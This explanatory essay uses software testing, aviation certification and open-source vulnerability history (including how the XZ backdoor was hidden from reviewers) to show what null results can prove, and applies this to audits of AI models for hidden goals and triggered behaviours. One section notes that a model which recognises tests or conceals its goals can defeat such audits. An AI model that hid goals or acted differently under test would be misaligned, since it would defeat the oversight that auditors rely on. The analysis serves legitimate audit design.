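# Proving Absence in Software Testing, Malware Analysis and Weapons Inspection as Precedents for AI Audits

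## What a search that finds nothing can show

A null result is the outcome of a search that finds nothing. A software tester gets one when a program passes every test, a malware scanner produces one for every file it does not recognise as malicious, and arms inspectors get one when they search a site and find no weapons. Auditors get one when they look inside an AI model for a goal that its developers never intended and find none. The people running these searches would like to conclude that what they looked for is not there. The best-known objection is that testing can show the presence of bugs in a program but never their absence, which the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* (1969).

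That working paper, dated August 1969, seems to be the earliest dated statement of the remark, though Dijkstra may well have made it before. He repeated it in October at a software engineering conference in Rome. In the proceedings, which NATO printed the next year, his sentence ("Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs") directly follows a claim by Alan Perlis, an American computer scientist, that a number of properly studied test cases will exhaust the testing problem.

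Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) argues that testing a mechanism as a black box, judging it only by its inputs and outputs, cannot convincingly demonstrate that it is correct. His university had bought a machine with circuitry for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed every one to be right. Testing a sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that one has to study the mechanism's internal structure. His *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) explains that one can then argue from the structure that if certain cases work,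 all the others must too, so only those few need testing.

### Proof of absence and evidence of absence

Dijkstra's "never" is about proof. A proof of absence shows that the thing is nowhere within a stated range, provided that its premises hold. Evidence of absence is an observation that merely makes absence more probable.

Testing can prove a program correct under special conditions. Hillel Wayne points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that if a function has finitely many inputs, trying them all proves it correct, though this is practical only when there are few. A tester can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that if the function is right for one member of a class it is right for every member, and then run one test per class. *Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) proves a general theorem that properly structured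 tests can demonstrate that a program has no errors. Using the theorem requires first showing that the tests are reliable in the theorem's sense, which may be no easier than proving the program correct directly.

A proof of correctness holds only if its assumptions do. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that run across several machines and whose developers had written machine-checked proofs of their correctness. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. One server, for example, crashed when only part of a client's request arrived, because its code relied on a single call to the operating system to deliver the whole request.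 Two of the tool bugs could lead the verifier to accept incorrect programs.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the work and searched specifically for bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, but found none there. This is a fairly good null result, because the same people, using the same methods, found plenty of bugs in adjacent parts of the systems, and their analysis of known bugs in unverified systems turned up many at the protocol level. They still caution that they cannot easily estimate how many bugs they missed.

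Outside mathematics and software, proof of this kind is rarely available, but a search that finds nothing can still be evidence of absence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows that this is true whenever somebody has actually searched, and the evidence they searched for is more probable if the thing exists than if it does not. In those cases the popular motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used in June 2002 about Iraq's weapons, is false. It holds where nobody has looked. Tuzet, who writes about legal argument, makes the same distinction in *On the Absence of Evidence* with the example of a man called Robert. Someone who has checked behind the door, under the bed and inside the wardrobe has good evidence that Robert is not in the room, but no evidence about whether he is in the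 next room.

### How much a null result is worth

Stephens is careful to add that his argument establishes the direction of the change in belief and leaves its size open. Three numbers settle the size. Let p be the prior probability that the thing is present, meaning the probability one gives it before the search. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the search finds the thing if it is there. Let f be the false alarm probability, the chance that the search reports the thing when it is not there. After a null result, Bayes' theorem gives

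probability that the thing is present = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the probability that the thing is there and the search misses it. The denominator adds the probability that the thing is absent and the search raises no alarm, which is the other way to get a null result.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 systems contain the thing being searched for (p = 10%) and the search never raises a false alarm (f = 0). With d = 90%, the search catches 90 of the 100 bad systems and passes the other 10 along with the 900 clean ones, so about 1.1% of the systems that pass are bad. With d = 20%, it catches 20 and passes 80, so about 8.2% of the systems that pass are bad. Two auditors can therefore both report that they found nothing when one has cut the probability from 10% to about 1.1% and the other only to about 8.2%.

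| Detection probability d | Still present after a null result, if p = 10% | Still present after a null result, if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 44% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

*The false alarm probability is zero throughout.*

The prior also matters, as the table's right-hand column shows, and people will often disagree about it. A null result can affect that disagreement only through d. A searcher who does not know d does not know how much evidence her null result provides. If she can narrow d down, she can use the average. If she thinks 90% and 20% are equally likely, she should use 55%, which leaves a probability of 4.8% in the example.

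False alarms weaken positive findings more than null results. With d = 90%, increasing f from 0 to 30% moves the probability remaining after a null result only from 1.1% to 1.6%, but three in four alarms are then false. Wayne observes that people mostly ignore compiler warnings, which report that something might be wrong. Searchers who want others to heed their alarms therefore have a reason to set a higher alarm threshold, which lowers d. If d equals f, the search raises the alarm as often on clean systems as on bad ones, so a null result leaves the prior unchanged.

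A second search raises d only if it can catch what the first one missed. Two searches with d = 50% each and unrelated blind spots have a combined d of 75%, which lowers the 10% to 2.7%. If they have the same blind spots, the combined d stays at 50%.

### The rule of three

If n repeated trials produce no failure, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 3/n. This means that if the rate were 3/n or higher, all n trials would be clean at most about one time in twenty. The bound comes from the chance of n clean trials in a row, which is (1 − r)^n if the true rate is r. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

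Medical researchers often use the rule. It entered the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, used it at the planning stage to calculate that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. This bound is useful, but it does not rule out rarer harms. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would have only about a 12% chance of appearing even once among 1,250 patients.

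The rule assumes that the trials are independent, so that each gives the failure a new chance to appear. Running an identical test a thousand times on a machine that always behaves the same way counts as one trial. The trials must also represent the conditions people care about. If a tester draws her cases from ordinary use and an attacker later picks the inputs most likely to cause trouble, 3/n does not bound the attacker's success rate.

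The rule of three also assumes that somebody notices each failure when it happens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, tells them that when a study reports "zero events" they should ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. If the staff recognise only half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. *Missing data as data*, which applies the rule to survey reports of burglaries, adds the condition that the people who report none are telling the truth.

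### What an audit of a model's internals is

The same arithmetic limits what testing an AI model's behaviour can show. To put an upper bound of one in a million on the rate at which a chatbot does some forbidden thing, a tester needs three million representative conversations in which this never happens. If the model can tell a test from ordinary use, no number of conversations is enough. The obvious response is to look inside the model, as Dijkstra recommended for the multiplier.

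An audit of a model's internals examines its weights and activations, and sometimes its behaviour, for hidden goals or abilities. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the numbers that the model computes from those weights when it processes a particular input. An auditor may be looking for a goal that the model pursues only in circumstances that ordinary conversations do not produce, a behaviour that a specific trigger sets off, or an ability that the model does not display under test. Auditors use interpretability methods, which try to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal workings. Insiders or outsiders can carry out this kind of audit, whereas an internal audit in accounting is done by a company's own staff.

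The parallel with Dijkstra is limited. He wanted programmers to write programs whose structure would support a proof, but a neural network's weights come from a training procedure that adjusts them until the outputs are good, and this need not make the result easy to read. There is also no specification of "no hidden goal" to check the weights against. For now, then, such an audit can supply evidence of absence but not proof, and the strength of that evidence depends on d as described above. Researchers can estimate d by training a planted goal into a model and seeing whether auditors find it, but it is unclear how closely a planted goal resembles one that arose by itself.

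### Four ways to miss

A search can come up empty for four reasons other than the thing's absence.

1. It did not look there. Dijkstra's sampler never tries the critical class of multiplications. The proofs that Fonseca and colleagues studied did not reach the code at the edges, and that is where most of the bugs were.
2. Its instrument is too coarse. A trial with 1,250 patients will usually show no sign of a harm that strikes one in 10,000, even if the doctors make no mistakes.
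3. The thing hides, or somebody hides it. Stephens imagines a cabin in the snow and a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. With that friend around, unmarked snow is just as likely after a bear's visit as without one, and it stops being evidence.
4. It looked for the wrong kind of thing. Wayne stresses that one proves conformance to a specification, which is not the same as correctness. If the specification leaves something out, the proof goes through and the bug stays.

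These call for different remedies. More time and more people help when the search left places out, and a finer instrument helps when the old one was too coarse. Neither helps much against concealment, because a detection probability measured on targets that do not hide may be a poor guide to the chance of finding one that does. Looking for the wrong kind of thing is perhaps the hardest problem for the searchers to notice. A thorough search with sharp instruments may have a measured d of 99% for the thing on its list and a d close to zero for the thing that is actually there.

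The same questions apply to every field that has to interpret null results: what its searchers look for, how they know their detection probability (if they know it), whether the target hides, and what the field allows a null result to mean. In drug safety, searchers look for a suspected harm, and the number of patients and the care taken in following them up give a fair idea of the chance of seeing it. The harm has no intent to hide, though patients and doctors may fail to report it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require a company that saw no cases in its trials to state the upper limit of the risk, 3/n, where n is the number of patients, instead of putting the risk at zero.

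## Aircraft software and the measurement of test coverage

Aviation regulators ask a software manufacturer to show that it followed a prescribed process, which includes measuring how much of the program its tests exercised. The more harm a failure could do, the more the tests must exercise. Drug regulators want a company that saw no harm in its trials to state how large the risk could still be, but aviation regulators do not ask for such a figure for software.

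DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA issued in December 2011, sets out the process. The Federal Aviation Administration circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes following the standard as one accepted way, though not the only one, to meet the US rules for aircraft software. Engineers first assess how severe the consequences of a software failure could be, which determines the software's level. The severities below come from *DO-178C Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, a guide by the tool vendor Verifysoft.

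| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | Statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect | None |

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code a set of tests has exercised. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage requires every decision, meaning a true-or-false expression such as the test in an "if" statement, to come out true at least once and false at least once. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires each separate condition inside a decision to take both values, and the tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

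### Tests from the requirements, coverage from the code

Testers write their tests from the requirements, which state what the software should do, rather than from the code. They then measure which parts of the code those tests ran. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that a tester who starts from the code tends to assume that whatever the code does is correct. She also cannot discover that the programmers forgot a requirement, because there is no code for it.

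When the measurement shows code that no test ran, the developers must find out why. The tests may be incomplete, or a requirement may be missing or badly written. The code may also be dead (nothing can reach it) or deliberately switched off in this version of the product. Testers must write any additional tests from the requirements, as they did the original ones.

Coverage analysis is partly meant to find functions that nobody asked for, which makes it the closest that aviation comes to an audit for hidden behaviour. If the tests show that all the intended functions work, and coverage analysis shows that the same tests reached all the code, an unintended function is less likely. RTCA claims only "a greater level of confidence" from this combination. Code that ran correctly in one test may still misbehave on other inputs.

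### MC/DC on a small example

The decision "(A and B) or C", in which A, B and C are each true or false, has eight possible combinations of inputs. Decision coverage requires only two of them, for example TTF (A and B true, C false), which makes the decision true, and FTF, which makes it false. These two tests would also pass if the programmer had written just "A".

MC/DC needs four tests: TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT. For each condition, two of these tests differ only in that condition and have different outcomes.

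- A: TTF gives true and FTF gives false.
- B: TTF gives true and TFF gives false.
- C: TFT gives true and TFF gives false.

A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2^n. Hayhurst and colleagues report that some decisions in Level A aircraft software have 36 or more conditions. Testing all combinations of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years, whereas MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

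The same example shows a drawback of this saving. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "A and (B or C)".

| Inputs (A, B, C) | Among the four tests? | (A and B) or C | A and (B or C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | Yes | True | True |
| FTF | Yes | False | False |
| TFF | Yes | False | False |
| TFT | Yes | True | True |
| TTT | No | True | True |
| FFF | No | False | False |
| FTT | No | True | False |
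| FFT | No | True | False |

All four tests pass and achieve full MC/DC on both the correct and the incorrect code, yet the incorrect code gives the wrong answer for two of the eight possible inputs. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, describe how MC/DC can miss this error and compare it with other simple mistakes. Tests usually catch a wrong operator, such as "or" in place of "and", or a wrong variable. If the requirement is "A and B" and the code has "A and C", eight minimal sets of tests satisfy MC/DC for the requirement, and only one of them misses the error. Whether tests catch misplaced brackets follows no clear pattern.

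100% coverage therefore does not mean a detection probability of 100%. Coverage measures where the search went, but d also depends on whether the search would have detected a fault there. The same is true of the coverage measures proposed for neural networks. Official guidance sometimes obscures this distinction. NASA's *Code Coverage for Safety Critical Software*, a handbook page on the agency's rule that safety-critical software must reach 100% MC/DC, says that full coverage leaves no "blind spots". The bracket error, which involves only three variables, is a counterexample.

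### The HETE-2 study

Companies rarely publish their test results, so there is little public evidence on whether MC/DC is worth its cost. Dupuy and Leveson (2000) provided some in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, which studied about 6,000 lines of C that made up the attitude control software of HETE-2, a small science satellite that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was building for NASA. This software keeps the satellite pointing in the right direction, and its failure could mean losing the satellite.

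The testers first checked the software against its specification in a simulator, without regard to the code's structure. These tests found a good number of errors, including a threshold that was 1,000 times too large. The testers then used coverage tools to find code that the tests had not exercised to the MC/DC standard, and wrote further tests for it. Most of this code handled errors, such as faulty sensor readings, that had never occurred in the simulator.

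Most of the new tests passed, but this second step exposed several errors that the first had missed.

- The programmers had changed the record of whether the solar paddles were open from a single digit (0 or 1) to four bits, one per paddle. Some of the code still checked for the value 1, which the record no longer took when all four were open. The software therefore used the wrong figures for the satellite's inertia. The wrong figures were so close to the right ones that the simulations had looked normal.
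- When one sun sensor reported an error, the software discarded the data from all of them. This made sense for a brief interruption but not for a sensor that had failed for good.
- Selecting an incorrect magnetometer value crashed the program, because a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) had never received a value.

Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson call this relatively expensive but stress that the extra tests exposed important errors. They also found that MC/DC was not much harder to reach than decision coverage, because only 11% of the decisions in the program had more than one condition, and the two criteria are the same for the rest.

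The study is better evidence for structural coverage in general than for MC/DC in particular. Dupuy and Leveson acknowledge that decision coverage could also have detected the paddle error, although they attribute this to a small detail of how the code was written. By their account, the error that only MC/DC would have exposed would have caused no damage. They warn that "one data point is inadequate to come to definitive conclusions". The study also cannot provide a detection probability, because nobody knows how many errors remained after both steps.

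### Split decisions and wrong requirements

Many in the industry dislike MC/DC. In a 1999 survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite, more than 75% of respondents called it difficult to achieve, and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. That cost gives developers an incentive to satisfy the criterion as cheaply as they can.

One way to weaken MC/DC is to split a decision into smaller ones. A programmer can replace "Z = (A and B) or C" with two lines, "X = A and B" and "Z = X or C". The program computes the same thing, but three tests, TTF, TFF and FTT, now give each line all the combinations that MC/DC requires. They do not show that A affects the final result, because the only test in which A is false has C true, and C makes Z true whatever A is. A tester who looked only at Z would see the same three results from a program that ignored A. Hayhurst and colleagues demonstrate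 the problem with a similar pair of statements. MC/DC still applies to each of the smaller lines, so splitting doesn't remove the check entirely. Splitting may also make the program worse. Dupuy and Leveson observe that the HETE-2 programmers' habit of writing simple decisions produced long nests of "if" and "else", which are prone to error and hard to read.

A more fundamental limit is that coverage compares tests with code, and both may follow a mistaken requirement. Coverage can still reveal code that the requirements omit. Using the HETE-2 tools, testers found code for checking sensor errors that no specification mentioned, and so learned that the specification was incomplete. But if a necessary safeguard is missing from both the requirements and the code, the tools cannot mark it as untested.

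The Boeing 737 MAX had a software function, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too high. MCAS took this angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors for it. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its final report on the Lion Air accident (2019), listed the reliance on a single sensor and mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond as contributing factors.

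Better coverage would probably not have prevented this. A test written from the requirements would feed in a high angle and expect the nose to go down, and the software would pass. Such tests could reach every statement and condition in the function. The software did not compare the reading with the other sensor's, and because no requirement called for that comparison, there was no code for it that a coverage tool could have reported as untested.

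The severity rating can be wrong too. The US National Transportation Safety Board reports in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019) that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. When Boeing checked this rating in a simulator, it did not simulate a false sensor reading, which would also have set off other alerts in the cockpit. These ratings determine the software level, so a rating that is too low can reduce the testing that the standard requires.

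### Independent reviewers and qualified tools

DO-178C's defenders can reply that coverage is only one of its many objectives, and that other people check the work. For Level A software, the standard requires developers to satisfy the MC/DC and decision coverage objectives "with independence", meaning that someone other than the code's author must do the verification, according to the summary of the previous version in Verifysoft's *DO-178B Certifications for avionics software with Testwell CTC++ Test Coverage Analyzer*. An independent reviewer may notice that a programmer has split a decision for convenience, or may read a requirement differently from the programmer. She is less likely to notice that a requirement is wrong if she and the programmer both treat the same document as the definition of correct. They will then tend to miss the same errors, and her check will add little to d.

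The standard also covers the reliability of the tools. A defective coverage tool could report that tests had exercised code when they had not, and everyone relying on it would make the same mistake. *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues, 2007) explains the rule. If a tool replaces or automates a step that the standard requires, and nobody checks its output, the developer must "qualify" the tool by showing that it gives at least as much confidence as that step. DO-178C has five levels of tool qualification. The strictest applies to tools whose output becomes part of Level A software, and which could therefore insert an error. Tools that can only fail to detect an error, such as coverage tools, fall into the two least strict levels.

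Surveys had found 31 coverage tools on the market, and engineers disagreed about what some of the coverage definitions meant. Santhanam and colleagues wrote a prototype set of test programs for checking such tools, ran it on three of them, and found anomalies in all three. The sample is small and the anomalies may not have hidden any real faults, but the result shows the value of testing a tool on cases where the tester already knows the right answer.

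Even an accurate tool may mislead if it measures coverage of the source code, because the aircraft runs the object code that a compiler produces from that source. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests that reach every statement of the source may reach 75% or less of the object code. For Level A, developers must therefore do extra verification on any object code that they cannot trace directly to the source.

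### One failure in a billion hours

All this effort goes into showing that the developers worked carefully. Regulators do not demand a direct measurement of how often the software fails, because the acceptable rate is far too low to measure.

The limit for a catastrophic failure is an average probability of about one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour, which the training firm Sassofia (2024) gives as the approximate meaning of "extremely improbable" in the European rules for large aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the number comes from a goal of less than one accident caused by system failures in every 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 potential failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed only a hundredth of that rate.

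Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10^-9 per hour takes about three billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three. That is roughly 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand. If the developers corrected a failure during that time, they would have a new program and would have to start counting again. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 60,000 hours without such a failure, the total of 60 million hours would only put the rate below 5 × 10^-8 per hour, which is 50 times the target.

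*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes from calculations of this kind that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. It examines two possible ways around the problem. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as developers fix bugs, still need too much testing. The second approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and choose between the versions' outputs by vote. If two versions each failed independently in one hour out of 100,000, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But the teams may make the same mistakes, and testing for this depends on joint failures that are far too rare to observe.

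Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). If an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability that the software will survive a further s hours is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the next billion. An assessor can claim more only with strong evidence from outside the tests. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that can be claimed with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

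Regulators fill the gap with development assurance. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a 2024 circular on the safety of aircraft systems, defines this as all the planned and systematic actions that show, "to an adequate level of confidence", that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The definition does not quantify that confidence. So when Level A software passes its tests with full MC/DC, the official conclusion is that the developer has met the standard's objectives. The billion-hour target applies to the aircraft's failure conditions, and the claim that Level A software is good enough for it rests on engineering judgement and the record of earlier aircraft. The FAA requires a manufacturer that wants to reuse old software to first review its service history, including safety problems and unresolved faults.

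Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, thinks this arrangement can make people give up on measurement too early. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), he argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case. Standards are unlikely to require it because it is not practical in every case, so a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's argument, which concerns extreme reliability targets. Measuring a failure rate of one in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 failure-free hours of testing, which is feasible for many systems.

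### Certification in 2025 and 2026

The coverage rules have changed little since DO-178B, the 1992 version, which had the same three criteria for Levels A to C. The FAA still listed its 2017 circular on DO-178C as active in March 2026. Its European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), also lets manufacturers use another method if it ensures equivalent software safety and the agency approves it. Manufacturers with a sound record under DO-178B may keep using their old processes for new software.

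The larger change has been in the assessment of whole systems, where the MCAS errors arose. After the 737 MAX accidents, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. As Congress instructed, the FAA tells manufacturers in its 2024 circular on system safety to clearly document certain technical details and failure modes, and how long pilots take to respond to them.

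## Flaws that years of public code review missed

DO-178C requires manufacturers to have someone other than the author check their most critical code. Much of the software that runs the internet has no such standard. Its developers, many of them volunteers, publish the source code and rely partly on strangers to read it and report mistakes. The American programmer Eric Raymond summed up the case for this approach in the late 1990s as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

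Raymond's fuller claim is that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost any problem and somebody will see how to fix it. This is plausible when users run into the problem. But a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit, may cause ordinary users no trouble for years, so people find it only if they look for it or happen to notice a side effect.

Four well-known flaws test the claim. The first three in the table were honest mistakes, and somebody planted the fourth.

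| Flaw | Entered the code | Came to light | Time unnoticed | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellshock, in Bash | August 1989 | September 2014 | 25 years | Stéphane Chazelas, thinking about how a feature might work |
| Random-number error in Debian's OpenSSL | September 2006 | May 2008 | 20 months | Luciano Bello, a Debian developer |
| Heartbleed, in OpenSSL | December 2011 | April 2014 | 27 months | Neel Mehta of Google and, separately, engineers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon |
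| Backdoor in XZ Utils | February 2024 | March 2024 | About 5 weeks | Andres Freund, investigating slow logins |

### Three accidents

OpenSSL is a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Robin Seggelmann, then a doctoral student in Germany, wrote a feature for it that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends some text and states its length, and the second sends the text back. Seggelmann's code did not check the stated length against the text, so an attacker could state a length longer than the text, and the server would also send back whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords.

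Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's core developers, reviewed the code and missed the absent check. According to The Register (2014), perhaps only he and the code's author studied it before other software makers adopted it. OpenSSL had about 430,000 lines of code, and Schneier complains in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that thousands of large companies used it for free but none took the time to review it. Heartbleed is weak evidence against Raymond because very few of the many people who could have looked at the code did so.

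Debian's error was in its own modified copy of OpenSSL, where OpenSSL's developers had little reason to look. Debian is a version of the Linux operating system run by volunteers, who adapt other people's software for it. One of them removed some lines from the OpenSSL code because Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, had produced warnings about them. Kinkhorst (2008) reports in *DSA 1571 vulnerability first introduced in 0.9.8c-1* that the first attempt put the modified file where it had no effect, and that the next version introduced the flaw by moving the file to the right place.

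The removed lines had fed unpredictable data into the generator that OpenSSL uses to make secret keys. Without them, almost the only thing that varied was a number between 1 and about 32,000, so an attacker could list every possible key of a given type. The maintainer had asked about the lines on an OpenSSL mailing list beforehand, and nobody who replied warned him of the danger. Ordinary tests would not have found the flaw either, because each key worked. The weakness shows only when someone compares many keys, and a set of a little over 200 has an even chance of containing a duplicate. *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), the advisory that Debian published on 13 May 2008, credits Bello with the discovery. Users had to replace every key they had made on an affected system since 17 September 2006, the date that TBS Certificates' *OpenSSL / Debian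 (DSA-1571) security notice* gives for the first faulty version.

Shellshock, a flaw in Bash, lasted much longer. Bash is the program that interprets typed commands on most Linux systems. One copy of Bash can pass small named programs, called functions, to another through environment variables, which are pieces of text that a program hands to the programs it starts. Ramey (2014), who maintains Bash, confirms in *when was shellshock introduced* that this feature dates from early August 1989. According to a message quoted in Riot (2014), Brian Fox, Bash's original author, publicly advertised it on the Usenet discussion network that September.

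The flaw was that Bash also ran any commands that followed the function. In 1989 the people who could set these variables could usually run commands anyway, so this gave them no new power. Web servers later began putting text from visitors' requests into environment variables, which let strangers run commands on the server. A reviewer who checked the feature against its original purpose might have found nothing wrong, because the danger came from a use that did not exist when Fox wrote it.

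Chazelas found the flaw without reading Bash's code. In July 2014 he had found a different vulnerability involving environment variables. According to his account in *Stéphane Chazelas: How DID you find Shellshock?* (2014), he then remembered the little-known feature, wondered how somebody might have implemented it, and realised that the simplest way would leave a big security hole. Within weeks of his report, other researchers found five more flaws in Bash. This suggests that hardly anyone had examined that code with an attacker in mind, although it had been public for 25 years.

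### The XZ backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files, and many Linux systems depend on its code. Over about two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan earned the maintainer's trust and the right to publish new versions. Version 5.6.0, released in February 2024, contained a backdoor (a hidden way in) that targeted SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote computers.

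Freund, a software engineer who says he is not a security researcher, noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processor time and that Valgrind was reporting errors. He traced both problems to the new version of XZ Utils. In his measurements, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with that version and 0.3 seconds without it. He reported the backdoor on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Few Linux distributions had adopted the new version by then, and most of those had done so only in pre-release editions.

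Unlike the three accidental flaws, someone planted this one and tried to hide it from reviewers. Part of the malicious code was only in the packaged files that distributions downloaded, so reviewers could not have found it in the public repository. Another part looked like test data, though no test in version 5.6.0 used it. Freund also found that the slowdown did not appear when he started the login program in an unusual way, which he thought was meant to hinder analysis. After the Valgrind errors appeared, the contributor changed the code to avoid them and discussed the "fixes" on mailing lists. Freund therefore thought it less likely that someone had hijacked the contributor's account.

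XZ can count partly in Raymond's favour. A user saw a symptom, and because the system was open he could trace it to its cause and publish the evidence. But the symptom was a half-second delay that the backdoor's author could perhaps have avoided, and code review had not caught the backdoor. On the day of the report, Delalande (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, asked for extra scrutiny of recent Linux kernel changes that involved the same person. Anyone who had already approved those changes had presumably assumed an honest author, so their approval was now weaker evidence that the changes were safe.

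### How long vulnerabilities last

Famous cases may be unusual. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects. They estimated how long each had been in the code before developers fixed it, based on when programmers had written the lines that the fix changed. The estimate for a single flaw is typically off by more than 900 days, but on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was already known, the method overestimated the average lifetime by only 117 days.

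The average flaw lifetime was about four years. It was about two years for Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, seven for OpenSSL and nearly nine for Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. The lifetimes of memory-related flaws did not fall significantly in projects that introduced fuzzing, an automated test that feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watches for crashes.

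The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. If this held for every flaw, a vulnerability that had survived ten years of review would be as likely to be found in the next year as a new one. An average lifetime of 1,501 days corresponds to about a 22% chance that a year of public review finds a given flaw. This estimate is probably too high, because the sample leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet.

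Data from people who keep vulnerabilities secret avoid some of this bias. RAND, an American research institute, obtained a private research group's records of 207 exploits (working attacks on vulnerabilities) from 2002 to 2016. Many exploited zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the public. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a set of slides on this research, reports that a vulnerability and its exploit survived for 6.9 years on average before becoming public. A quarter lasted less than 1.5 years and a quarter more than 9.5.

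In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the vulnerabilities that the group held. The average lifetime would imply about 14% a year if flaws were disclosed at a steady rate, so the true figure is uncertain. If d, the chance that an existing flaw is reported in a given year, is 10%, a year without a report lowers a 10% probability that a flaw exists to only 9.1%. Ablon cautions that the results apply only to similar collections. Groups like this one also keep flaws that are useful for attacks, and these may be harder to find than most.

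### Old bugs that AI-assisted searches found

Since 2024, AI systems have also been reviewing code that people have read and tested for decades. Any vulnerability they find in old code shows that every earlier search that found nothing had missed it.

Google's agent Big Sleep found its first real vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database program, in October 2024 (Google Project Zero, 2024). In July 2025 Google announced that the agent had found another, which had escaped years of fuzzing and manual inspection, according to Techzine. The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* reports that, according to Google, only attackers had known about this flaw before Big Sleep found it. If so, the defenders found nothing because their searches were unlikely to catch the flaw, and somebody with more motivation or better methods had already found it.

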